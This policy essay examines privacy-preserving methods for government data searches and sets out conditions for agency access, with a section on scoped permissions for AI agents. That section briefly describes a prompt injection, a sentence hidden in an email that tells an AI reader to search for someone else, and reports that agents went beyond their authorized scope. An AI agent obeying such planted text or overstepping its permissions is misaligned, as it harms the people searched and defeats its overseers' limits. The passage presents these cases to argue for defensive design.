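The police could add names they have no good reason to check. If they listed all of a city's residents, they would learn which residents were flying. The airline would see how long the list was but couldn't read the names, so the secrecy that protects suspects would also hide misuse from the airline. To prevent such misuse, an independent official would have to approve the list before the police used it.

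Private set intersection also handles misspellings poorly. "Ana" and "Anna" become unrelated numbers, so the software can't give partial credit for a near match the way Fellegi and Sunter's method does. Verslype and colleagues assume that all the files share an exact identifier, and note that approximate matching takes much more computing and communication.

#### Filters that governments already exchange

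In FCInet, a network of tax and financial-crime investigators in several countries, an agency turns chosen details, such as names and birth dates, into a coded filter and sends it to an agency abroad. The receiving agency tests its own records against the filter. According to FCInet, the filter reveals only information that both agencies have.

*Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021), a legal study of the network, explains that the software deliberately produces some false matches. A match therefore shows only that the sender probably has the same person on file. The sender learns of the match only if the recipient follows up with an ordinary request for information.

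As with rare threats, most matches may be wrong. Suppose a filter wrongly matches 1% of names, and an agency tests 100,000 names, of which 50 are really on both lists. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,050 matches would be wrong. Following up every match would give a foreign agency the names of about 1,000 people it wasn't investigating.

Geelhoed and Hoving conclude that the filters are still personal data, so purpose limitation applies to them. They advised against regular exchanges between tax authorities and criminal investigators, and FCInet keeps the two in separate networks. The EU's financial intelligence units, which receive reports of suspicious transactions from banks, use the same technology in FIU.net. O'Donoghue (2025) reports in *FIU.net goes live, sharing fincrime info among EU states* that an upgraded version started on February 3, 2025.

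### Computing with data that nobody reveals

Private set intersection is one kind of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate an agreed result without showing each other their data. Suppose three agencies want to know their total number of fraud cases. An agency with 12 cases splits that number into three random parts, such as 50, −61 and 23. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the other agencies, which do the same with their own numbers. Each agency then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. These sums add up to the total, and no agency learns another's number unless two of them work together.

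In 2015, Estonian researchers used the technique to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. *Students and Taxes* (2016), by Dan Bogdanov and colleagues, describes how they linked ten million tax records with half a million education records without either office revealing its data to the other.

The parties still learn the result, which can reveal more than they intended. If only two agencies add up their cases, each can subtract its own number to get the other's. Secure computation also doesn't make predictions more accurate. The imaginary system that searched 100 million people for plotters could in principle run entirely on encrypted data, but it would still flag 99,999 harmless people.

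### Searching data without copying them

A simpler approach is to leave records with the organization that holds them and send the question there. Scientists often do this in a secure research environment, a computer system that lets them analyze sensitive data but not download it.

OpenSAFELY, which researchers built to study English health records during the COVID-19 pandemic, is a strict example. A researcher writes an analysis and tests it on made-up patients. The system then runs the code on real records in the data centers that already store them for doctors. Before releasing the results to the researcher, staff check them and remove any counts small enough to identify someone. The system publishes the code so outsiders can see what each researcher did. In *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (2020), Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues analyzed the records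 of more than 17 million adults this way.

This prevents a researcher from taking a copy of the data or running an unrelated search later, and the organization that holds the data can end the researcher's access.

Checking each result separately can miss what two results reveal together. Suppose a clinic reports that 12 of its 51 patients have a certain illness. One patient leaves, and the next day the clinic reports 11 of 50. Anyone who knows who left now knows that person has the illness, even though neither report includes names.

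An environment where staff check results before release suits epidemic forecasts better than searches for suspects. Staff can remove anything that identifies a patient, but a police search is useless if it doesn't identify anyone. Leaving the data with its holder also gives little protection if the holder answers every question automatically.

### Hiding names until someone authorizes their release

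The Total Information Awareness program funded research on ways for analysts to study people's behavior without knowing who they were. Taipale, who defended this kind of data analysis, recommended "separating knowledge of behavior from knowledge of identity".

DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes a "privacy appliance", hardware and software that would control access to a database. If an analyst searched for the pattern of van rentals and fertilizer purchases described earlier, the appliance would first remove the names. The analyst could then ask for more details about one of the matches, while the appliance kept track of how much its answers revealed together. Once that total reached a set limit, the appliance would stop answering until the analyst justified the next question and got approval. The analyst would also need approval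 to learn the person's name.

DARPA wanted an oversight authority to control the privacy appliance, and it wanted the public to know how the appliance worked. But work on it stopped before it was finished, when Congress ended the program's funding to protect people's privacy, according to the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*.

Even as a plan, the design had serious gaps. The National Academies point out that data that is safe to release from each of two databases may identify people when combined. The designers planned to hide individuals in groups with similar records, but gave few details of how analysts would work with such groups. Their method also did not limit what an authorized user could learn from a full set of linked records.

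Removing names also protects people less than it seems to. Four approximate locations, each with a time, are enough to single out most phone users, and language models can now link some anonymous accounts to real people. An analyst who can see a person's whole travel history may be able to identify that person without being given a name.

#### Who gives permission?

In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance* (2005), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney proposed a system that would start with anonymous data and reveal more about people as the evidence against them grew. Software, rather than a human judge, would decide when to reveal more.

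Letting software reveal the name of everyone whose score exceeds a threshold would be faster than requiring a human judge's authorization, but most of the people named would be harmless. A judge wouldn't do much better if the score were the only evidence. Authorization helps when the judge can ask for other evidence, such as a witness or a suspicious purchase that investigators have confirmed.

The EU's 2016 directive on passenger records applies a simple version of the idea by requiring officials to mask names, contact details and other identifying information after six months. They may then unmask a record only if a court or another competent national authority approves. But this protects people mainly from later searches, because automated screening happens before a flight, when names are still visible.

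### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random error to published results so that they reveal very little about any one person. It could prevent the problem at the clinic, because if each total is off by a random amount, nobody can subtract one from the other and be sure whether the missing patient was ill.

The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

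P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) protect people better but make the results less accurate. For a simple count, a standard method adds random error that averages 1/ε in size.

The definition also limits what anyone can learn about a person. Suppose the odds that a certain man is plotting an attack are 1 in 100,000, and his record would say so if he were. Someone who sees a published result should multiply these odds by the following ratio:

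P(result if he is a plotter) / P(result if he is not)

If all the other records are fixed, the two cases differ only in his record, so the ratio is at most e^ε. At ε = 1 this is about 2.7, so the odds can rise to at most about 2.7 in 100,000.

| ε | Average error in a count | Highest possible odds, starting from 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 person | 2.7 in 100,000 |
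| 5 | 0.2 people | 148 in 100,000 |
| 11.5 | 0.09 people | About even |

Differential privacy works well for trends because the error it adds, about one person, hardly matters in a weekly count of 5,000 flu cases. But strong differential privacy can't be used to flag individual suspects. To raise the odds that a man is a plotter from 1 in 100,000 to even, a result has to be about 100,000 times as likely if he is a plotter as if he isn't. That requires an ε of at least 11.5, which gives him almost no protection.

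The limit of e^ε holds only if the other records are fixed. If a family of five always catches flu together, their records change together and the limit becomes e^(5ε). At ε = 1, the odds for one of them could rise by a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. The values of ε also add up when an agency publishes several results from the same records, so it has to cap the total and stop publishing from them once it reaches the cap.

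The US Census Bureau used a slightly weaker form of differential privacy for the 2020 census, with a total ε of 19.61 for the figures that states use to draw voting districts. Taken literally, this would allow a person's odds to rise by a factor of more than 300 million. An attacker could approach that worst case only by combining many tables, but such a large ε offers a very weak formal guarantee. The bureau chose it because people needed accurate figures for small areas.

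### Logs that are hard to falsify

An official who misuses a database may want to delete the evidence. A tamper-evident log can't prevent this, but it makes the change detectable.

The software runs each log entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone changes even one letter, the fingerprint comes out completely different. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

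*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of entry *n*. Editing entry 500 in a log of 10,000 changes its fingerprint and the 9,500 that follow.

This doesn't work if the operator holds the only copy, because the operator can edit an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints within seconds. Someone outside the agency has to hold a fingerprint from before the change. For example, the system could send its latest fingerprint every hour to a court, an inspector general and a committee of legislators. They wouldn't need to see the entries, so suspects' names would stay secret. If an auditor later recalculated the chain and got a different fingerprint from the court's, someone must have changed the log.

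The holders should not all depend on the operator, because it could then persuade them to replace their fingerprints. At least one outsider also needs a full copy of the log, encrypted if necessary, because a fingerprint can prove that an entry has changed but can't restore the original.

Web browsers rely on a similar technique. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, records the digital certificates used to verify websites' identities. Anyone can check that nobody has removed a certificate or shown different versions of the log to different people. Major browsers reject most certificates that aren't in these logs.

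A hash chain protects only what the software records. It would not have revealed the FBI's filtered searches, which never appeared in a log. It also doesn't show whether the stated reason for a search is true. If an officer looks up a former partner and gives the reason as "drug investigation", the entry is still valid, and an independent reader has to notice that the reason is false.

### Permissions for AI agents

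An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. An investigator might ask one to find everyone who has lived with a suspect, and the agent would decide which databases to search and what to search for next. If it uses the investigator's own account, it can access all the data the investigator can. At one search per second, it could run 86,400 searches in a day.

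A safer design gives the agent a separate permission for each task. The permission might cover one suspect's address history in two databases, allow up to 50 results and expire after an hour. The agent has to attach it to every search, and the database rejects any search the permission doesn't cover. The agent can't extend its own permission, so if it finds a housemate who looks suspicious, an official has to decide whether to issue a new one. Any other agent it asks for help gets no more access than the first agent has.

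The database has to enforce limits on what an agent sees and reveals, because telling the agent to stay within them isn't enough. In 2026, AI laboratories found that their own agents had gone beyond their authorized scope. Someone can also mislead an agent through the data it reads. For example, a suspect might hide a sentence in an email telling any AI that reads it to search for somebody else. If the agent follows the instruction, a narrow permission stops the search.

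Cloud-computing companies already issue short-lived permissions to ordinary programs on a huge scale, but there is little public evidence of how well these permissions work for agents that search government records. An agent that gets 30 permissions, each for a single fact about the same person, can still put together a detailed profile. The database therefore needs to track what the agent has already retrieved, much as the privacy appliance would have done with analysts.

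Officials may also stop reading the requests. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes ten hours. The agency can issue broader permissions to reduce the number of requests, but then the agent can do more before anyone looks at its work.

### What software can't decide

These tools can restrict how an agency uses data, but people still have to decide whether a search is justified. In the system Verslype and colleagues describe, a board approves each research project and signs a file that sets out its terms before the software links any records.

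Legal approval may not be enough either. DARPA promised Congress that any use of Total Information Awareness would comply with the law, and it was funding privacy research, but the National Academies conclude that legality did not settle the public's concerns about how much power the program would give investigators.

Segal and colleagues call the choice between privacy and effective law enforcement a "false dichotomy". Their argument is good for the bank robberies, because investigators knew three places and times, and a judge could easily see why a phone near all three banks mattered. But a government could use the same software to find everyone who attended three protests. The software would encrypt the bystanders' numbers just as securely and finish just as quickly, so the search would go ahead unless someone refused it.

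## What conditions should access have to meet?

Officials who can refuse a search, or access to a whole dataset, need a way to decide when to do so. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) sets out a detailed method. The controversy over Total Information Awareness was one reason for the study, and the Department of Homeland Security co-sponsored it, according to Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008). William Perry, a former defense secretary who co-chaired the committee, said that it wasn't enough for the government to obey the law if the law was inadequate.

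### The 2008 framework

The committee drew up 12 questions about whether a program works and 20 about whether it is lawful and consistent with American values. It wanted officials to answer them before deploying a program, at regular intervals afterward, and whenever they changed the program or put it to a new use.

The questions about effectiveness begin with the program's purpose, because nobody can judge whether it works without knowing what it is for. Officials then have to show that the idea has a scientific basis and that it works in tests, including tests on historical data and attempts by a "red team" to beat the system without its operators knowing about the test. They also have to consider less intrusive alternatives. The committee insisted that no agency or vendor should do all the testing of its own program, and that agencies should report their failures as well as their successes.

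The questions about law and values cover whether the program needs personal data at all, how often it flags harmless people, what happens to them, and who is responsible for correcting mistakes. A program that uses sensitive data, or data that a third party supplied without people's consent, would need outside approval, usually from a court. Independent auditors would check every program at least once a year.

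A National Research Council committee found that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It was referring to software that searches large databases for any unusual pattern that might indicate a plot. Such patterns would match far more harmless activities than plots, and investigators would not have time to check them all. The committee did think that analysts could usefully look for patterns from earlier attacks, or for the preparations that an attack on a particular target would require. The results could help an agency decide where to send its investigators, but officials should never arrest or search someone, or deny them a right, because of a match alone.

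This finding is now 18 years old. One obstacle the committee listed was that most data on terrorists was text, video and audio, which software now handles much better. But its main reasons were that plots are rare and that plotters' records look much like everyone else's, and better software changes neither.

### What later programs adopted and ignored

The National Research Council found "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of the programs that existed in 2008. It acknowledged that earlier groups had given much the same advice and that the government had mostly failed to follow it.

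Airline screening in the United States is the best example of conditions set before deployment. In May 2003 the government told Congress that CAPPS II, a planned system for rating passengers, was for aviation security, not law enforcement. By August the plan also covered people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes. The government dropped CAPPS II in 2004, and Congress blocked its replacement, Secure Flight, until auditors had checked ten conditions, including a way for passengers to appeal and safeguards against large numbers of false positives. In 2009 the auditors found that the program had generally met nine conditions and conditionally met the tenth. By then Secure Flight only compared passengers with watchlists, so the delay also gave officials time to choose a narrower system.

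In the Transportation Security Administration's SPOT program, officers watch airport passengers for suspicious behavior. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that TSA began deploying SPOT in fiscal year 2007 without validating its scientific basis and had since spent about $900 million on it. GAO examined reviews of more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behavior no better, or only slightly better, than chance. GAO told Congress that TSA had fully carried out 10 of 11 earlier recommendations by October 2013, so an agency can follow nearly all of an auditor's advice without showing that its program works.

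Intelligence agencies adopted a weaker kind of evaluation. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked for a way to assess how well counterterrorism programs work. Six months later the board listed this recommendation as "not implemented", according to The Intercept (2015). The government responded with *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016), published by ODNI, the office that coordinates the agencies. Staff count the reports that each source produces and how often other reports cite them. They also ask experts to divide an imaginary sum, such as a thousand coins, among the sources according to their value. These are sensible ways to learn which sources analysts like, but the paper describes no count of people wrongly flagged and no test of what analysts would have found without a given source.

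The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) came closer to such a test when it examined the phone records program that replaced the NSA's bulk collection in 2015. According to PCLOB, the NSA received 434 million records under the program in 2018, concerning more than 19 million phone numbers. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, reports that only two of the 15 intelligence reports that used the records gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led agents to look into a person and take no further action, and the other led to an investigation. The program cost at least $100 million. In a statement published with PCLOB's report, two board members concluded that "the game is not worth the candle", though they thought a better-designed program might succeed. This is the right sort of evidence, but it came after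 the NSA had suspended the program.

*New National Counterterrorism Center Guidelines Require Strong Oversight* (Kloster, Zuckerman and Malcolm, 2013) describes 2012 rules that expanded the center's power to obtain, keep and analyze federal data, partly in response to the failed airliner bombing of Christmas 2009. Documents the CIA (2022) released show that the board was still recommending periodic checks of whether one of the agency's data programs was useful.

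### Before the agency gets any data

An agency could work through most of the committee's questions in order, and its access to each new data source would depend on the results. This procedure would be stricter than the original framework because each source would be tested separately and access would end automatically.

The agency should first name the threat and the action that a flag may trigger. "Finding people who smuggle drugs through airports, so that a customs officer can check their booking" is specific enough to test and rules out passing the same flags to immigration officers, whereas "improving security" is too vague. The agency should also say in advance how many extra cases a new data source would have to reveal to justify access, because once it has the results, it could call any gain sufficient.

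Next, the agency tests its method on past data. The National Research Council suggested hiding the records of known terrorists in an artificial population and checking whether the software finds them, which exposes hardly anyone's real data. Its committee considered success on past events necessary but not sufficient, since new plots may look different. The testers also have to remove anything investigators added to a file after becoming suspicious.

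### Adding one source at a time

Suppose a customs agency has enough staff to review 10,000 people a year and finds 120 real cases using its existing data. (All the numbers here are invented.) Testers add tax records to one copy of the system and travel records to another, and each copy chooses 10,000 people to review. The tax records cover 60 million people whose returns the agency couldn't see before, and the travel records cover the journeys of 30 million people.

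| Data | Real cases | Harmless people reviewed | Extra cases | People newly exposed per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 120 | 9,880 | – | – |
| With tax records | 126 | 9,874 | 6 | 10 million |
| With travel records | 180 | 9,820 | 60 | 500,000 |

The tax records clearly fail. They expose ten million people for each extra case, and even that small gain may be due to chance, because a count of about 120 can easily vary by ten or so. The 60 extra cases from the travel records are very unlikely to be due to chance.

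Whether those 60 cases justify exposing 30 million people's journeys is a political decision. The exposure might be justified to catch people traffickers but not to catch people with undeclared cigarettes. The number of people exposed is also only a rough measure of the harm, since a file of flight bookings reveals less about someone than their therapy notes. Still, the ratio gives legislators a definite figure to debate. Without it, the agency could truthfully say that both sources found more criminals and leave out how many people each one exposed.

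The comparison is fair only if the agency reviews the same number of people with and without the travel records. If the version with travel records could flag 20,000 people, it would probably find more cases just because officers had checked twice as many people. The National Research Council also assumed that people would set the threshold for review according to the resources available. When the number of reviews is fixed, each extra real case replaces a harmless person among those checked, so using the travel records spares 60 people a pointless check.

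The testers should hold the reviewers' hours constant instead of the number of reviews, since extra data makes each review slower. They should also compare the benefit of adding data with the benefit of adding staff. If the next 1,000 people on the original list included six real cases, the agency could match the gain from the tax records by hiring more reviewers, without opening anyone's tax return.

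Sources can overlap. If the system found 180 cases with travel records alone and 183 with travel and tax records together, the tax records would add only three. Testers therefore have to compare results with and without each new source the agency requests, and they should occasionally remove an old source to see whether it still contributes.

### Approval, a trial and published results

A court or another body that doesn't benefit from the program then decides whether to allow a trial. It needs to see every test the agency ran, including the failures, because an agency that tries 20 versions and submits only the best one may be submitting a lucky result.

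A live trial is necessary because past data can't show whether the new version is right about people nobody investigated. The trial might run the old and new versions side by side at two airports for six months, without telling reviewers which version had flagged a person. The National Research Council recommended starting at a modest number of sites, partly because small changes are easier to reverse.

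Afterward the agency publishes how many people it screened and flagged, how many flags were right, wrong or unresolved, and what officials did to the people concerned. It must count unresolved flags separately. If Texas had counted the unchecked voters on its SAVE list as noncitizens, the system would have looked more accurate than it was. The agency should also report figures for each method, because no one can tell from Germany's passenger screening totals whether its pattern matching works.

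### Notice and compensation

People can't correct a mistake they don't know about. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the US no-fly list. The government fought her lawsuit for eight years, partly by invoking secrecy, before a judge ordered it in 2014 to correct its records.

The National Research Council allowed redress to range from an apology to money. At a minimum, it wanted the government to acknowledge the harm and act to prevent a repeat, for example by correcting the data. When records are joined, the correction also has to reach every agency that received the flag, or the error will return from another agency's copy.

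An agency should notify people it wrongly flagged if it stopped or searched them, refused them something, or kept or shared the flag. It can delay the notice if an investigation is still under way. If an officer only glances at a booking and clears the passenger within a minute, a letter might cause more distress than the check did, and deleting the flag may be enough. Similarly, under American wiretap law, the people named in a wiretap order normally learn of it within 90 days after the tapping ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay.

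Compensation also makes errors cost the agency money, which gives it a reason to stop fewer people or choose them better. If officers stopped all 9,820 harmless people in the example and the agency paid each of them $76, the amount Alek Schott requested from the Texas county that searched his truck, the total would be about $746,000 a year.

### Ending access by default

Access to each source should end on a fixed date unless the approving body renews it. For renewal, the agency would have to show that its reviewers still find more cases with the source than without it, for the same amount of reviewing. If access is not renewed, the agency should lose its connection to the source, delete its copies of the data, and stop using models it trained on them.

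Reviews are easy to postpone, and an agency with open-ended permission keeps its access when that happens. If access expires automatically, the agency loses it unless the review takes place on time. Congress let the law behind the phone records program expire in March 2020. The expiry date has to apply to the access itself, however, and not only to the law that authorizes it, because collection under Section 702 could continue even after the section lapsed.

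### Stricter conditions for stronger action

The conditions for access should become stricter as the consequences for individuals grow. Putting a flu forecast through the same procedure as a list of suspects would be wasteful.

| Use | Data | Evidence | Approval | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an event in a region | Totals without names | Forecasts beat a simple method on later events | The agency, which publishes its method | Public correction |
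| Flagging a named person for review | Named records, one source at a time | Enough extra cases in a live trial | An independent body, for each source | Deletion, and notice if the flag had consequences |
| Searching, detaining or refusing someone | Records about that person | Facts besides the flag | A judge or similar authority, for each person | Reasons, a hearing and compensation |

In the example, 1.8% of the people reviewed using travel records are real cases. That could be good enough for choosing which bookings to read, but not for arresting anyone. An arrest needs facts that didn't contribute to the flag. If a bank transfer produced the flag, an officer can't cite the same transfer as independent grounds for a search.

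Some actions fall between these categories. No judge could approve every bag search at an airport, so a legislature might allow brief checks there under general rules. A roadside search that follows a secret tip belongs with the coercive actions, even if the officer cites a hanging air freshener as the reason for the stop.

The National Research Council also distinguished between what people can do and what they intend. Buying explosives is evidence of capability. Officials usually have to infer intent from someone's friends, memberships or reading, which a free country tries hardest to leave alone. A system that relies on such information should face stricter conditions, even if its flags lead only to a review.

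### What the agencies can say against this

#### Publication would help the enemy

An agency can usually publish totals while keeping its criteria secret, even if it says that publishing results would reveal how it works. Germany does this, and the oversight board did it for the phone records. Where even the totals are sensitive, the National Research Council wanted experts with security clearances to do the evaluation.

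Public evaluation works less well for very rare threats. If an agency reported that it had found no bomb plots in five years, plotters might conclude that the system couldn't detect them. Secret evaluation avoids this problem, but the public then has to trust the evaluators. The president can also fire the evaluators or leave their posts empty, as happened at the oversight board.

#### Attackers adapt

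A source that worked in the trial may fail once smugglers learn about it. Red teams can look for ways around the system beforehand, and regular renewal ends access to sources that no longer help find cases. The National Research Council pointed out that evasion also puts terrorists at a disadvantage when they have to abandon familiar methods for untested ones.

A red team can try only the tricks its members think of, and a yearly review may discover a new one months too late. Notifying people who have been cleared adds another problem, because a smuggler cleared by mistake would learn that something had drawn officers' attention. The committee replied that a program should be robust enough to withstand such manipulation, but its reply doesn't explain how to achieve this. Delaying the notices and leaving the criteria out of them would reduce the risk but not remove it.

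#### Emergencies can't wait

Investigators searching for a bomber should not have to run a six-month trial first. A good emergency procedure would let a senior official open one source for a few days to look for a named suspect or follow a specific lead, with a full log and a court review soon afterward. The attorney general can already approve emergency surveillance of suspected foreign agents and then apply to the surveillance court within seven days.

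Opening everyone's data to an untested pattern search during a crisis is much harder to justify. The National Research Council rejected the argument that a new program is "better than doing nothing", because false leads can take investigators away from real ones. An emergency procedure can still go wrong if the emergency doesn't end. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, renewed it for almost two years, and then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. A fixed time limit helps only if legislators are willing to let the powers expire.

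#### There are too few attacks to test on

The customs example works because the agency finds 120 real cases a year. An agency looking for terrorist attacks might find one or none. It can instead test its system on more common crimes that often precede an attack, such as buying illegal weapons, or have a red team plant the records of imaginary plotters. It can also measure its false alarms accurately, because that doesn't require any attacks.

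None of this measures how many real attackers the system would catch, who might behave quite differently from imaginary ones. The agency would know the downsides of its search fairly well but have little idea of the benefit.

A nuclear or biological attack would be so terrible that even a small chance of preventing it could justify access, but only if there is some reason to think the new source provides that chance. Without a test, nobody can tell a small chance from none, and the same argument would justify opening every other database. An agency without such a test could keep working with artificial data and searching for the contacts of known suspects, but it would not get everyone's records for pattern-based searches. If one of those searches would have stopped an attack, refusing access would turn out to be a terrible mistake, and no procedure can rule that out.
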